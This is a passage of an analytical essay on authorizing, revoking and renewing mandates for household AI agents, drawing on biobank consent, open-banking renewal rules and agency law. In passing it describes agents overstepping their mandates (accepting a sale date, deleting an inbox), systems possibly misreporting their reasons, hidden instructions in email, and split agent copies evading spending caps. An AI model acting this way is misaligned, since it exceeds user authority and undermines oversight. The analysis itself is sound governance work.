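*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) addresses this problem. Its main example can be adapted to a household setting. A man's agent has reserved a van to move his mother's furniture and has left a message in a booking service's queue that will confirm the reservation overnight. The man presses "cancel", and the software acknowledges it. He revokes the agent's access token, and the agent's program shuts down. All three steps work, but the service still confirms the van at two in the morning because the message is still in its queue.

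Canceling the credential fails here because the service checked it when it accepted the reservation and may not check it again before confirming. The agent may also have used the token to obtain another one, or to set up a job with its own login. Canceling the task also fails, because two common standards, the Model Context Protocol (for connecting agents to tools) and Agent2Agent (for passing tasks between agents), treat cancellation as a request. An acknowledgement means that the other side received the request or tried to act on it, but the work may continue.

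Zhu and Wang therefore set a much stricter test for when authority has ended:

1. A central record marks the permission as ended. From then on, nobody can use it to issue new credentials, pass authority to another agent or widen what an agent may do.
2. Every service through which the agent could act installs its own block. The service checks for the block just before an action becomes final and refuses anything that relies on the old permission.
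3. Each service accounts for whatever could still carry the permission forward, such as tasks, timers, reservations, queued messages and other credentials. It has to show that each one is finished or blocked, that its action became final before the block, or that it now runs under someone else's valid permission.
4. The services match up everything they passed to one another. Without this, the booking service and the payment service could each truthfully report that nothing was pending while a message was on its way between them.

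A separate program then checks signed reports from all the services and returns one of three results: the authority has ended, it hasn't, or nobody can tell. If a service doesn't answer, the result is that nobody can tell, however long the man waits.

The exception for someone else's permission matters when people share an agent. Suppose the man's sister has authorized the same booking agent to move her half of the furniture. Shutting the agent down would cancel her van too, but the agent mustn't continue his job by filing it under her name. Zhu and Wang let a job continue only if her permission alone covers the same remaining work, and only after a new, recorded decision. If the job needed permission from both of them, his withdrawal ends it.

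Zhu and Wang wrote a program that follows these rules and tested it on 17 cases. The cases involved no real email provider, bank or shop, and the "actions" were only entries in a record. The most useful cases compared ways of stopping an action that a separate program had already scheduled:

| What they did | Runs | Did the scheduled action go through? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation request, which the program acknowledged | 2 | Yes, both times |
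| Ended the permission in the central record, with no block at the service | 1 | Yes |
| Ended the permission and installed the block | 2 | No |

The block also held when the system restarted and when a program with out-of-date information tried to act. All 17 cases came out as Zhu and Wang expected. A separate checking program reached the same result in every case and detected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

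Since Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the expected results, this shows only that their program follows their design, not that a real company could or would run it. They also prove mathematically that the program never wrongly declares an authority ended, but the proof assumes that someone has listed every service the agent could reach and that each one can install a block. A small removal firm's booking page almost certainly can't install one. For the man, the verdict would often be that nobody can tell whether the authority has ended, which is still more useful than a message saying "canceled".

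### Cleaning up

Even a complete revocation leaves in place everything that became final before the blocks took effect. Zhu and Wang explicitly make no promise that revocation will undo those actions, erase information that someone has already seen, or reverse physical events. They treat repair as separate work that needs its own authorization.

An agent that has lost its access to the mailbox and the card can't cancel the orders it placed. The man can cancel them himself or give an agent a new, short mandate that covers only cancellations. After what happened with the house, he may prefer to do it himself, but then he needs to know what the agent did.

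How much he can reverse depends on the action. The command in Yue's screenshot moved mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so she had a good chance of getting it back. A shop may cancel an order before it ships. He can't unsend the email that accepted a date for the sale, so he can only write again and hope the lawyer hasn't told the buyer.

### People who haven't heard

The law gives him another reason to contact people quickly. A principal can be bound by what an agent does without permission if the principal's own conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it doesn't automatically end when the agent's actual permission does. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, it lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably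 believe that the agent still has permission, which usually means until they have notice that it has ended.

An English case from 1857, *Summers v Solomon*, shows how this works between people. A shop owner's manager regularly ordered jewelry from a supplier, and the owner paid the bills. After leaving the job, the manager ordered more jewelry in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because he had never told the supplier that the manager had left.

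The man is in a similar position with his grocer. If he has paid for the agent's orders every week since January, and a forgotten scheduled job places another order after he ends the mandate, the grocer has good reason to expect payment. The man can prevent this by sending the grocer a short message that the mandate has ended, as the shop owner could have done in 1857.

The parallel isn't exact, because courts developed this rule for human agents. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. That may not help the man, because the grocer can argue that orders placed by the man's tool were his own. The American model law that makes electronic agents' contracts binding also supports that argument.

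Notice of withdrawal is also less convincing when the agent has been writing from the principal's own address. If the lawyer gets one email accepting the sale date and another withdrawing the acceptance, both from the same account, she can't tell which one the man wrote, so he would do better to phone her. Before he deletes the agent's account, he should save its history, which may be the only full list of the people he needs to tell.

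## Where does the comparison between biobanks and AI agents hold, and where does it fail?

A UK Biobank participant and the man with the household agent both gave permission before anyone could list what it would cover, and researchers developed dynamic consent for that problem. But a biobank has staff, committees and published rules to manage the permission, while the man has little besides a settings page and the company that built it. When a participant leaves UK Biobank, its staff and contractors deal with the researchers who hold her data, whereas the man has to phone the lawyer himself when he withdraws permission.

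Most of the differences between them make the model harder to transfer:

| | Biobank | Household agent | Effect on the case for dynamic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person authorizes | Use of samples and data already handed over | New actions in the person's name | Helps, because the person can judge the result |
| How many decisions arise | One or two notices in two years | Dozens a day | Helps settings, hurts case-by-case requests |
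| Staying within scope | A committee checks each project beforehand | The agent chooses its own next step | Hurts |
| Who else checks | Ethics and access committees | Usually only the vendor | Hurts |
| Who reports to the person | Study staff | Often the agent itself | Hurts, but other records can help |
| Whether the thing authorized changes | The sample stays the same | Updates change the agent | Helps, if the vendor gives notice |
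| Who else is affected | Mainly relatives | Anyone the agent writes to, buys from or reads about | Hurts |
| What leaving costs the person | Almost nothing | More with every month of use | Hurts |

### Errands and research

The stakes of a single action are higher with an agent than with a biobank. An email accepting a sale date may bind the man within minutes, whereas a heart study that uses a stored blood sample doesn't commit the donor to anything. But this difference also removes one of the main objections to dynamic consent. Sheehan and colleagues argued that research isn't like a sandwich shop, where customers know best what they want. With his groceries and letters, the man is like the customer, because nobody is better placed to say whether he wants the agent to answer the lawyer.

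He also notices more than a biobank participant does. If the coffee doesn't arrive, he knows, whereas a participant whose data went to an insurer's project would see no difference in her own life. But he won't notice everything. If an agent gives his address to a restaurant and then fails to get a table, he sees no sign that it shared the address.

AI agents present people with far more decisions than biobanks do. CTRL users who asked for notices about data sharing received at most two in more than two years. The simulated assistant in Yan's experiment attempted 18 actions in one day, and at that rate it would attempt more than 6,500 in a year. The lack of consent fatigue in CTRL therefore can't be used to predict whether people would tire of authorizing agents.

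One instruction can also set off many actions. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of a person who asks an agent why sales have dropped. The agent may choose an analysis, search a database and fetch outside market data, although the person approved only the question. Maurice Sikkink of Stormly, the analytics company behind the example, thinks a consent prompt at every step would make agents almost pointless. He would set clear limits on the agent and make sure people can trace each result back to the original request. Sikkink has a commercial interest in this view, but the developers who had to click every few seconds made the same complaint. CHRIS similarly has a fixed frame with a few settings inside it.

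However, an agent can keep to each of its permissions and still combine them in a way that nobody agreed to. In another of ITPro's examples, a company's agent has approval to read customer records in one system and to write to a marketing platform in another, and it copies customers' details across. Similarly, if the man lets his agent read the papers about his mother's house and write to the buyer's lawyer, it could tell the lawyer the lowest price the family would accept without breaking either rule.

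CTRL has a milder form of this weakness. Helen can't refuse a particular pairing of organization and purpose, but a committee reads each application before any data are released and may spot a combination she couldn't rule out. An agent, by contrast, makes its own combinations as it works.

### Who checks the work, and who describes it

CHRIS has several layers of oversight that don't depend on participants paying attention. According to *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks*, an internal committee handles everyday matters such as access to data and samples. Three external bodies oversee the study: an ethics board, a scientific board, and the committee on major changes, which includes participants and people from the local health service. The study publishes its rules, including those for what happens if it closes.

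A participant who never opens her MyCHRIS account still has all these protections, whereas a user who approves his agent's prompts without reading them has only those the vendor built in, such as the reviewing model in Claude Code.

Helen and the man also hear about events from different sources. When Australian Genomics shares Helen's data with a health department, the notice comes from the study, not the department. The only account the man reads of an agent's work is often written by the agent itself. In their report on the Valencia workshop, Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may see only the final output, even when the important step came earlier, in a task the agent passed to another service. Another company may hold the log of that step. A confident account can also lead people to stop checking, a tendency known as automation bias. Jenkins and colleagues cite research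 suggesting that advanced systems may misreport their reasons strategically, but don't claim that agents will necessarily learn to do so.

That is a serious weakness, because people can only revise a permission sensibly if they know how the agent has used it. But the man has sources that a biobank participant lacks. His email provider keeps a copy of what the agent sent, his bank lists the payments and the grocer issues receipts. Software could compile a monthly report from those records without involving the agent, and he would have more reason to trust it than the agent's own summary. The report would cover what the agent sent and bought better than what it read. It would also reveal intimate details about his household. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, since the logs that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance.

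### Permission for an agent that has changed

An AI agent can change after a person authorizes it, whereas a blood sample from 2011 is still the same sample in 2026. Scientists can learn more from the sample, and CHRIS allowed for that by asking participants to consent again when its follow-up phase began. An agent's vendor may replace the model, add tools or alter a default, as Anthropic did when it made automated review the starting mode in Claude Code. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may pass an audit and then behave differently after an update or a new connection. They call for rules on who watches for such changes, who may suspend an agent's approval and what evidence justifies certifying it again.

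A company can also weaken people's choices without changing their settings. Google Analytics once had a feature that let businesses stop visitors' data from reaching Google's advertising network. ITPro reports that after Google disabled it, the share of the world's biggest websites that ignored American visitors' opt-outs rose from 81% to 87%. In Europe, the share that kept tracking people who had rejected cookies rose from 52% to 56%. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, and the rates were already high before the change. Still, visitors who had already opted out had no reason to revisit their choice.

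The case for renewing consent is stronger for agents than for biobanks, because after an update, a permission given in January may apply to a different agent. The vendor has to contact the user about the update, since a settings page they can visit at any time doesn't help if they don't know the agent has changed.

### People who never agreed

Genetic research affects the donor's relatives, who share part of her genome. An agent affects a wider and less predictable group. The man's inbox contains his sister's messages, and the lawyer and the grocer act on what the agent writes. Even mundane information can put other people at risk. Jenkins and colleagues imagine someone using a pet-care assistant's delivery schedule to work out when a home is empty, which endangers everyone who lives there. They ask whose consent should govern such effects, and suggest that agents acting for several people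 will need some way to negotiate consent among them.

*Delegation Rights* makes a similar point in economic terms. Some of the losses from an agent's mistakes fall on shops, websites and other people instead of the company that supplies it, so the company has too little incentive to invest in safety. Giving the man better settings wouldn't correct this, because those losses don't fall on him either. One person's consent can't authorize harm to somebody else, however carefully he manages it. In a biobank, an ethics committee can weigh the interests of relatives.

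### Two ways to read an unused control

Hardly anyone changes their answers on a consent platform, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Haas and colleagues question the investment, and a harsher critic could say the model has failed. A defender could say the controls are an inexpensive safeguard that most people never need but that matters a great deal to a few.

The biobank record fits the idea of insurance better, partly because participants did use the controls once, when they joined. In CTRL, 75 of the 91 users allowed universities to use their data, but only 41 allowed companies. In CHRIS, 190 people refused to let their data be shared through research databases, and 42 refused sharing even with contracted partners, but all of them could stay in the study. The doubters Haas and colleagues identified in Mackenzie's Mission chose stricter settings and still took part.

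Nobody has yet seen whether being able to change consent choices protects participants in a scandal, because none of the dynamic consent platforms studied had one while researchers were counting changes. UK Biobank did have scandals, but it had no setting that let participants refuse to share data with insurers and stay in the study. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect that more CHRIS participants may change their answers as the study grows and shares more data, and Haas and colleagues think dynamic consent may prove more valuable in research that lasts decades.

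The argument that unused controls show dynamic consent has failed doesn't apply well to AI agents. Biobank participants had little to react to, but an agent gives its user something to react to every day. Many Claude Code users respond by writing permission rules and interrupting the agent. Many of those rules allow almost anything, so people seem to use the controls partly to stop the prompts, which is a reason to worry about how they use them.

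The insurance argument applies better to AI agents, but it assumes that only a few people need the controls. In Yan's experiment, even the best-protected group let through nearly three unrequested actions each in one day. Yan had planted those actions, but even if they were much rarer, most users would eventually have something to correct. If users changed their settings as rarely as CHRIS participants did, almost none of them would correct it.

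Insurance also works in a biobank because most of the possible harm hasn't happened yet when someone acts. A donor who objects after five years still keeps her sample out of decades of later studies, whereas the agent may already have accepted the sale date when the man objects after five minutes. A committee also works on the donor's behalf while she does nothing.

So the controls are worth offering even if few people use them. They are also relatively cheap for agents, because a vendor can spread the cost over millions of users, whereas a small study such as RUDY Japan has few participants. But they can't be the main protection. An agent also needs cautious default settings, and its users need to be told what it has done without having to look for it.

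### Is there an institution behind the agent?

A more general objection is that someone who installs an agent at home lacks the whole institution, not just its committees. Mascalzoni and colleagues defend the settings in CHRIS by pointing to the strong governance around them, which implies that the settings work because of the institution.

The vendor comes closest to filling the role. It writes the rules, reviews some actions and can block dangerous ones for everybody. But it generally benefits when people use the agent more, and its users have no seat on a committee like the one in South Tyrol. Jenkins and colleagues count model developers, platform operators and advertisers among the outsiders who may steer an agent through default settings, contract terms and commercial incentives. Biobank scientists also have an interest in participants saying yes, which is a good reason to have an ethics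 board outside the study.

Employees have an institution of a kind in their company's IT department. Vaibhav Antil, who runs the privacy software company Privado, told ITPro that this department needs to decide which actions are too dangerous, even when an employee has permission to do them. For instance, it might disconnect Claude from staff email, because attackers can hide instructions to the agent in a message. But the department works for the company, and someone using an agent at home doesn't have one.

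Certification might provide some of what is missing. *Delegation Rights* compares ways to decide whether an agent may work inside a user's account on a website. A website that makes the decision can protect its systems, but it can also shut out agents that threaten its business. Leaving the decision to the user gives the agent's supplier too little reason to protect other people. *Delegation Rights* favors requiring websites to admit agents that meet an agreed standard and letting them refuse the rest. To qualify, an agent would need to have the user's explicit and revocable authorization, allow audits, and limit the data it takes.

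In the paper's simulations, certification lost less of the possible benefit than either alternative. The simulations use illustrative numbers, so they show that the argument is coherent but provide little evidence of how well a real scheme would work. Certifying an agent would also be more like approving a biobank than approving a study. Certification could establish that the man can stop his agent, but not whether his request covered accepting a sale date.

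The law covers other parts of the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but a household assistant probably isn't one. ITPro mentions new California rules that require businesses using AI for significant decisions to notify consumers beforehand, let them opt out, and answer questions about what the system did. Those rules protect people from a company's AI, but the man's trouble is with his own. A British digital identity framework is closer to his situation because it gives guidance on proving who granted an authority, when, and what it covered. Harry Varatharasan of ComplyCube, which sells identity checks, told ITPro that such frameworks still fall short on revocation and on reauthorizing an agent.

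None of these bodies does for the man what the data access committee does for Helen. The committee judges a proposed use before it happens, and it has no agent to sell. A reviewing model from a different company might come close. *From Chat to Agent* proposes AI "privacy guardians" that would help protect people when they deal with other AI systems, but the man would also need a reason to trust the guardian.

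The objection is sound for now, but it doesn't mean he should do without the controls. UK Biobank had institutions that still let participants down, and a person whose institutions are weak needs his own controls even more.

### Many reasonable steps

So far the worry has been about single bad actions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could also lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small changes, without any bad action or any AI system seizing power.

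Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human labor and cooperation, so they can't ignore human needs for long. This dependence weakens as AI takes over more of the work. Firms and government offices each have reason to replace people with AI, because those that refuse may fall behind. Elections and other formal processes continue but decide less, and anyone who opts out alone is put at a disadvantage. Changes in one area also reinforce changes in others, since economic power shapes culture and politics. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

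They are writing about whole societies, and one man forgetting how to compare grocery prices isn't a step towards that outcome. But the same pattern can occur in one household. In January a man's agent orders coffee. In March he lets it move money between accounts, because a payment nearly bounced. In May it begins to answer his sister about their mother's estate, because he has fallen behind with the letters. By autumn it tracks every renewal date and disputed bill, and it has the only complete record of what the family told the lawyer. He had a good reason for each step, but he never decided to become unable to manage without the agent.

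In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost influence in individual use of AI. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the risk that users would come away with false beliefs, adopt judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The ratings measure only risk, and in most cases the researchers couldn't see what happened next. But they found some users who had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Those users had to send the messages themselves, whereas an agent can send them on a user's behalf.

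### When leaving costs too much

The man can disconnect his agent as easily in December as in January, but doing so now causes him more trouble. Suppose that doing without the agent would have taken up one evening in January and would take up three weekends in December. He has reason to keep the agent as long as it causes him less trouble than leaving would. In January he would have dropped an agent that wasted two of his evenings, but in December he will keep one that wastes several. His right to withdraw is formally the same, but it protects him against much less.

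Leaving an AI agent is hard partly because of what it remembers. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how people come to rely on an AI system to keep track of their commitments and preferences. If they can't take this history to another provider, they lose it when they leave, and this gives the provider power over them.

People may also lose the habit of doing the work. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that the longer AI does a task, the harder people will find it to take the task back, and that there will be no single moment when they could notice the loss. In the final stage, which it calls preference inversion, a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task adequately alone, and denies or plays down the loss. Someone who could still do the task, or who knows what he has given up, is just delegating. This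 is a theory, but the distinction is useful. Sharma and colleagues draw a similar one, arguing that being unable to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower a person who uses GPS. The man needn't relearn how to find the cheapest coffee, but he does need to know what he owes and what the agent has promised in his name.

The harm can also be emotional. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand dependence on chatbots, some participants felt they needed the chatbot constantly and were distressed when it was unavailable.

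Helen would face nothing like this if she left Australian Genomics. She would miss some news and perhaps a future result, but her daily life doesn't depend on the study. Most of the harm would be to the research. This makes the right to withdraw a real safeguard in a biobank, but it also means that biobanks' experience with withdrawal can't show that the right would protect people who use AI agents.

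Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same test to whole societies. They ask whether people could reverse delegation to AI in practice, whatever their rights are on paper. They don't regard delegation in itself as a loss of power, because people may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They also note that fallback systems make stopping easier. The man's fallback could be as simple as his own list of bills, renewal dates and contacts, kept somewhere the agent doesn't control.

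### Would a regular review catch the drift?

Small steps are easier to see together than one at a time. If the man compared his January and December mandates, he would see that the agent he set up to buy coffee now writes to his sister about their mother's house. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think measuring human influence over time could reveal the drift in societies.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual scenarios are too pessimistic about whether people will notice. The scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, as if nobody would object or organize against it. Jedlička finds this implausible because people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. The argument is stronger for societies than for one man at home, who has no movement to join. But other people may notice for him. His sister, for example,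 might be the first to ask why his letters no longer sound like him. In the study of young adults, people who knew a heavy user described conversations that kept stopping while the user looked something up with AI.

A review can also miss the drift, especially if the only question is whether he is satisfied. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them. Someone who has reached preference inversion would, by definition, play down the loss. And if the agent prepares the review, he has only the agent's own account of what it did.

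A better review would test directly how hard it is to leave. The man could switch the agent off for a week and see what goes wrong. If the bills get paid and he can find the lawyer's letters, he could leave if he had to. Otherwise, he learns what to add to his list before the agent gives him a reason to leave. He should try this early, because a week without the agent would disrupt only a few errands in March, but by December he may keep finding reasons to put it off.

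## When should an agent's mandate expire or come back for renewal?

The man with the household agent may never get around to switching it off for a week, just as most biobank participants never went back to their settings. Consent platforms usually leave earlier choices in force until someone changes them, but a permission with an expiry date ends even if he forgets about it. Britain and Australia both put time limits on access to people's bank data, and their experience shows how much the results depend on the effort of renewing.

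A date is only one of the events that could bring the mandate back to him:

| What brings the mandate back | What it costs him | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, such as every 90 days | Renewing things he still wants, and a broken service if he forgets | Anything that goes wrong between dates |
| The end of a task | A new permission for each errand | Work with no clear end, such as keeping the kitchen stocked |
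| Months without use | Almost nothing | Every permission the agent uses regularly |
| A spending or volume limit | Delays to purchases he wanted | Harm that costs nothing, such as an email accepting a sale date |
| A material change (new model, new tools, wider scope) | A decision about a change he may not understand | Drift in an agent that hasn't changed |
| A monthly summary with choices | Time to read it | Whatever the summary leaves out, and harm he can no longer undo |

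### Bank logins every 90 days

Open banking lets people share their bank data with other companies, such as an app that adds up spending across several accounts. Since September 2019, British rules have required banks to check a customer's identity more strictly online, a process called strong customer authentication. Customers using such an app had to repeat this check with their bank every 90 days, or the app lost access.

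The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, consulted on the rule in 2021 and changed it that November. Duncan (2021) quotes industry feedback that the 90-day check was "onerous" and led to "high customer drop-out rates". The FCA cited one trade association's report that companies lost 20% to 40% of their customers at the 90-day mark, according to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*.

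That range supports two opposite conclusions. If the people who left had lost interest in the app, the rule worked as intended by closing access to bank data they no longer wanted to share. If they still wanted the app but gave up on the login, the rule took away a service they had chosen. A count of lost customers can't separate the two groups, and a trade association whose members lose customers has reason to assume the second explanation.

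According to its *Regulator Assessment* (2021), the FCA knew of no data for predicting how many more people would use open banking after the change, or how many fewer would leave. It relied largely on the 90 responses to its consultation, of which three opposed dropping the repeated check and two wanted to go further. Firms with a stake in a rule are more likely to answer a consultation than customers who find the rule mildly annoying or useful.

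Under the new rule, the bank checks the customer's identity when she first connects the app. After that, the company behind the app must get her explicit consent at least every 90 days under the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication*. If she doesn't reconfirm, the company must stop collecting her data, and she can reconfirm several named accounts with one answer, according to PwC's *FCA clarifies safeguarding and SCA requirements for payment and e-money firms*. The rule is an optional exemption for banks. It took effect on 26 March 2022, and the FCA strongly encouraged banks to adopt it by the end of September.

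The FCA kept the 90-day interval and the principle that access ends unless the customer renews consent, and only made renewal easier. It estimated that the change would cost a one-time total of about £3.3 million across 746 firms, which is a small price for removing a step that every customer had to repeat four times a year.

But the change also meant that the company that benefits from renewal, rather than the bank, now asks the customer to renew. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, told it that the most secure arrangement was for customers to give consent directly to their bank. The panel also wanted firms to design the reminders to minimize fraud, which is a sensible concern because someone who expects a message every 90 days asking her to reconnect an account is an easier target for a fake one. An agent's renewal notice has both problems,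 since the vendor benefits when the user renews and a criminal who knows the schedule could imitate the notice.

When an app loses access to bank data, its user sees an out-of-date chart, but when an agent's mandate lapses, a bill may go unpaid or half a grocery order may never arrive. An agent should therefore lose its powers in stages. For instance, on the expiry date it could stop taking on new tasks, finish the payments its user has already scheduled, and send the user a list of what it has dropped. As with any revocation, a job the agent has already handed to another company may continue after the mandate expires.

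Britain has not yet settled its rules on payments by AI agents. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), HM Treasury expects agents to buy and pay for things on people's behalf. It cites a review that found the technical standards behind strong authentication had reduced fraud but burdened customers, and it plans to revoke the existing regulations so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes. It also asks about consent standards for payments by agents, as Linklaters notes in *UK to future-proof payment services*.

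### A year at most in Australia

Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people share data held by their bank or energy company with accredited firms. According to the Data Standards Body's summary of the rules, a consent covers either a single occasion or a set period of up to 12 months. The firm must let the customer choose the period or get her agreement to one it proposes. When the period ends, the firm must handle any data it no longer needs as one of the scheme's privacy safeguards requires. Expiry therefore applies to the data as well as the access, which is rare in agent settings.

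The Australian bank IMB tells customers in *How long does my Open Banking consent remain active?* that they must create a new consent to continue after 12 months. Customers may be able to change a consent sooner, because the Australian Government (2020) changed the rules to let firms offer amendments while a consent is running. These amendments can add or remove uses, types of data or accounts, or change how long the consent lasts. The rules as compiled by the Australian Government (2025) have separate provisions for amending, withdrawing and timing a consent, and another for inviting a customer to amend one, so a firm can suggest a change without threatening to end the service.

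The limit proved too short for some businesses. Australia has since raised the maximum from 12 months to seven years for certain consents that business customers give, according to Bright Law's *Operational changes to CDR Rules*. These customers can still choose a shorter period and withdraw at any time. The Australian Government (2024) also amended the consent process to improve the consumer experience. British and Australian regulators have both eased their renewal rules, mainly because of the trouble that renewal caused. Neither change rested on a published count of people whom a lapse had protected, and such a count would be hard to make because the harm that a lapse prevents never happens and so can't be observed.

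If the man had reviewed his January mandate every 90 days, he would have seen the bank transfers that began in March at the start of April, and the letters to his sister that began in May at the end of June. Both reviews would have come before the agent wrote to the lawyer in September. With a 12-month review, he would have seen everything at once the following January. A year may suit an app that only reads data, but it is too long for an agent that can take on new kinds of work every few weeks.

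### Permissions nobody uses

Android, Google's phone operating system, removes sensitive permissions from apps that people haven't used for a few months. If someone reopens the app, it has to ask for those permissions again. This is the least burdensome form of expiry, because people don't have to answer anything at the time, and it affects only apps they had stopped using.

An agent that runs every day would never be unused, but some of its permissions might be. If a user let it read his bank transactions for one tax form in February and it hasn't looked since, that permission could lapse in May without his noticing. He would be a little safer, because an attacker who took over the agent could no longer read his transactions.

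It is hard to decide what counts as use. When a person opens an app on her phone, she shows that she still wants it. An agent can use a permission a hundred times without the user knowing, so its activity isn't evidence that he still wants it to have that permission. A rule for agents should instead count the user's own actions, such as making a request that needs the permission or visiting the settings page. Under that rule, many permissions that the agent uses daily would come up for renewal, and expiry for dormancy would amount to expiry on a fixed date.

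### Ending with the errand

Many errands have a natural end, and the agent's permission can end with them. The man's agent needs permission to book a removal van only until the van has come. *Delegation Rights* applies this principle to certification, the scheme under which websites would have to admit approved agents. Approval to compare products shouldn't cover paying for them, and approval to summarize messages shouldn't cover sending any. The requirements should be stricter when an agent acts on information than when it only handles it, and stricter still when the action is irreversible, costly or legally significant, or when a mistake would harm other people.

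The paper also describes more fully what a person should know when she authorizes an agent: which agent it is, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, what it may do, and which actions need separate confirmation. It would require separate confirmation for irreversible transfers of money, changes to security settings, legally binding submissions, deletion of important data, and medical or legal messages. Logs would record the authorization behind each action. Ending the mandate would cancel the agent's credentials, halt pending work and, where the law or the terms provide for it, start the deletion of data.

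Under those requirements, the man's agent would have had to ask him before accepting the sale date, whatever he had said about routine messages. But the paper doesn't recommend how long a mandate should last. It requires that people know the duration, and an agent's vendor could meet that requirement by telling them the mandate has no end. The requirements are also a policy proposal that nobody has tried on users, and the evidence on prompts gives reason to doubt that people will always read a separate confirmation carefully.

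Software can express much finer limits than a calendar date. Ibrahim and Li treat a delegation as a term with conditions attached, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", and the system checks the conditions each time the agent acts. A ten-second limit would suit a single payment, since the agent doesn't need the permission after paying. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company's network, in which case the permission stops working when the agent leaves and works again when it returns. If one agent passes part of a job to another, the scope of the permission can shrink but not grow.

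Someone still has to decide when the errand is over. If the agent decides, it can extend its own permission by leaving a task open. And most of the man's mandate covers tasks that never finish, such as groceries, appointments and routine letters.

Asking for permission again on every new task would bring back the frequent prompts, so several research systems reuse earlier answers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* describes two of them, IsolateGPT and GAAP, which turn each of the user's decisions into a rule for later requests. A third, Prudentia, asks again every time a request conflicts with its default policies. If a user answers carelessly, a system that reuses the answer will repeat the mistake.

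Conleash, another proposal for authorizing agents, reuses an approval only within set bounds. Suppose a man approves a message to his dentist about an appointment. If the approval is bounded by recipient and subject, the agent could send the dentist a second message about an appointment without asking, but it would have to ask before writing to his lawyer or attaching a bank statement. "Always allow" has no such bounds, and "allow once" would make the agent ask again for the second message. However, somebody has to choose the bounds, and bounds that are too narrow produce nearly as many prompts as asking every time. The reason for a bounded approval can also end while the approval is still in force, so it still needs an end date.

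### Spending and volume limits

A spending limit works whether or not anyone is paying attention. If a user sets a limit of $300 a month, the agent can waste at most $300 before it has to come back to them. An approval prompt offers no such guarantee. A volume limit does the same for other actions. For example, a limit of 20 deletions a day would have slowed the agent that cleared Summer Yue's inbox long before she reached her computer.

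Limits on an agent's spending or number of actions protect users only against harm that comes in quantity. An agent can accept a date for the sale of a house in one email, which spends nothing and stays within any reasonable limit on emails. Under a $300 monthly cap, it can also make many small purchases the user doesn't want. If an expensive birthday present brings the agent to the cap in the third week, the user will probably raise the cap. If they raise it every month, it no longer reflects a decision about how much they are willing to lose.

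A cap can also fail without its owner ever seeing it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, imagine an agent that may spend 100 units and that produces two improved versions of itself. Each version is harmless and fits the original permission, so a system that checks them one at a time gives each the full 100-unit limit, and together they can spend 200. Similarly, if one version may read private data and the other may message outsiders, the pair can leak data although no one authorized either to do so.

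### A new version of the agent

Zhu and Wang's answer is to treat permission as something that software can divide but never copy. They set out rules for each way an agent can change:

- **Replacement.** The old version loses its permission in the same step that gives the new one what remains of it, so the two never hold it together.
- **Splitting.** Two or more successors share whatever the original had not yet spent.
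- **Going back to an earlier version.** The restored version counts as new. It doesn't recover money that its predecessor spent, or permissions that somebody has since revoked.
- **Starting afresh.** If the person has ended the old permission, a successor can continue only with a new grant from a source that doesn't depend on the old one.

The evidence that a new version is fit to take over also has to come from sources that version doesn't control. Zhu and Wang built a program that follows these rules and tested it on 32 scenarios, each in two technical settings. All 64 answers matched the expected ones. As with their work on revocation, they wrote the scenarios themselves, and the guarantees assume that every action passes through the system that checks permission.

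Few household agents rewrite their own code today, but vendors replace the models behind them, and the spending limit should carry over in the same way. If the man has spent $250 of his $300 when a new model arrives, the new model should have $50 left. If the vendor runs the old and new models side by side for a week, they should share that $50.

These rules settle how much authority a new version gets, but Zhu and Wang say the rules don't establish that it behaves like the old one. A new model could inherit the right budget and still classify different messages as routine. The man should decide whether to accept that difference, but the rules let the replacement go ahead without asking him as long as it passes the checks.

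Asking him about every update wouldn't work either. He can't judge a new model from its name, and if updates came every few weeks he would soon accept them all. Under proposals for clinical agents, only material changes require renewed consent, but someone still has to decide which changes are material. Two cases seem clear. A new tool or a wider scope lets the agent do something he never considered, so the new power should stay off until he turns it on. A security fix that doesn't change the agent's behavior needs only a line in the monthly summary.

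A new model falls between these cases. A vendor could run it on the man's last month of requests, without sending anything, and show him only the cases where it would have acted differently from the old one. If the new model would have answered the lawyer where the old one asked the man first, he would see that before it happened. Apparently no one has published a study of this with ordinary users. The vendor would also have to keep a month of his requests, which he may not want.

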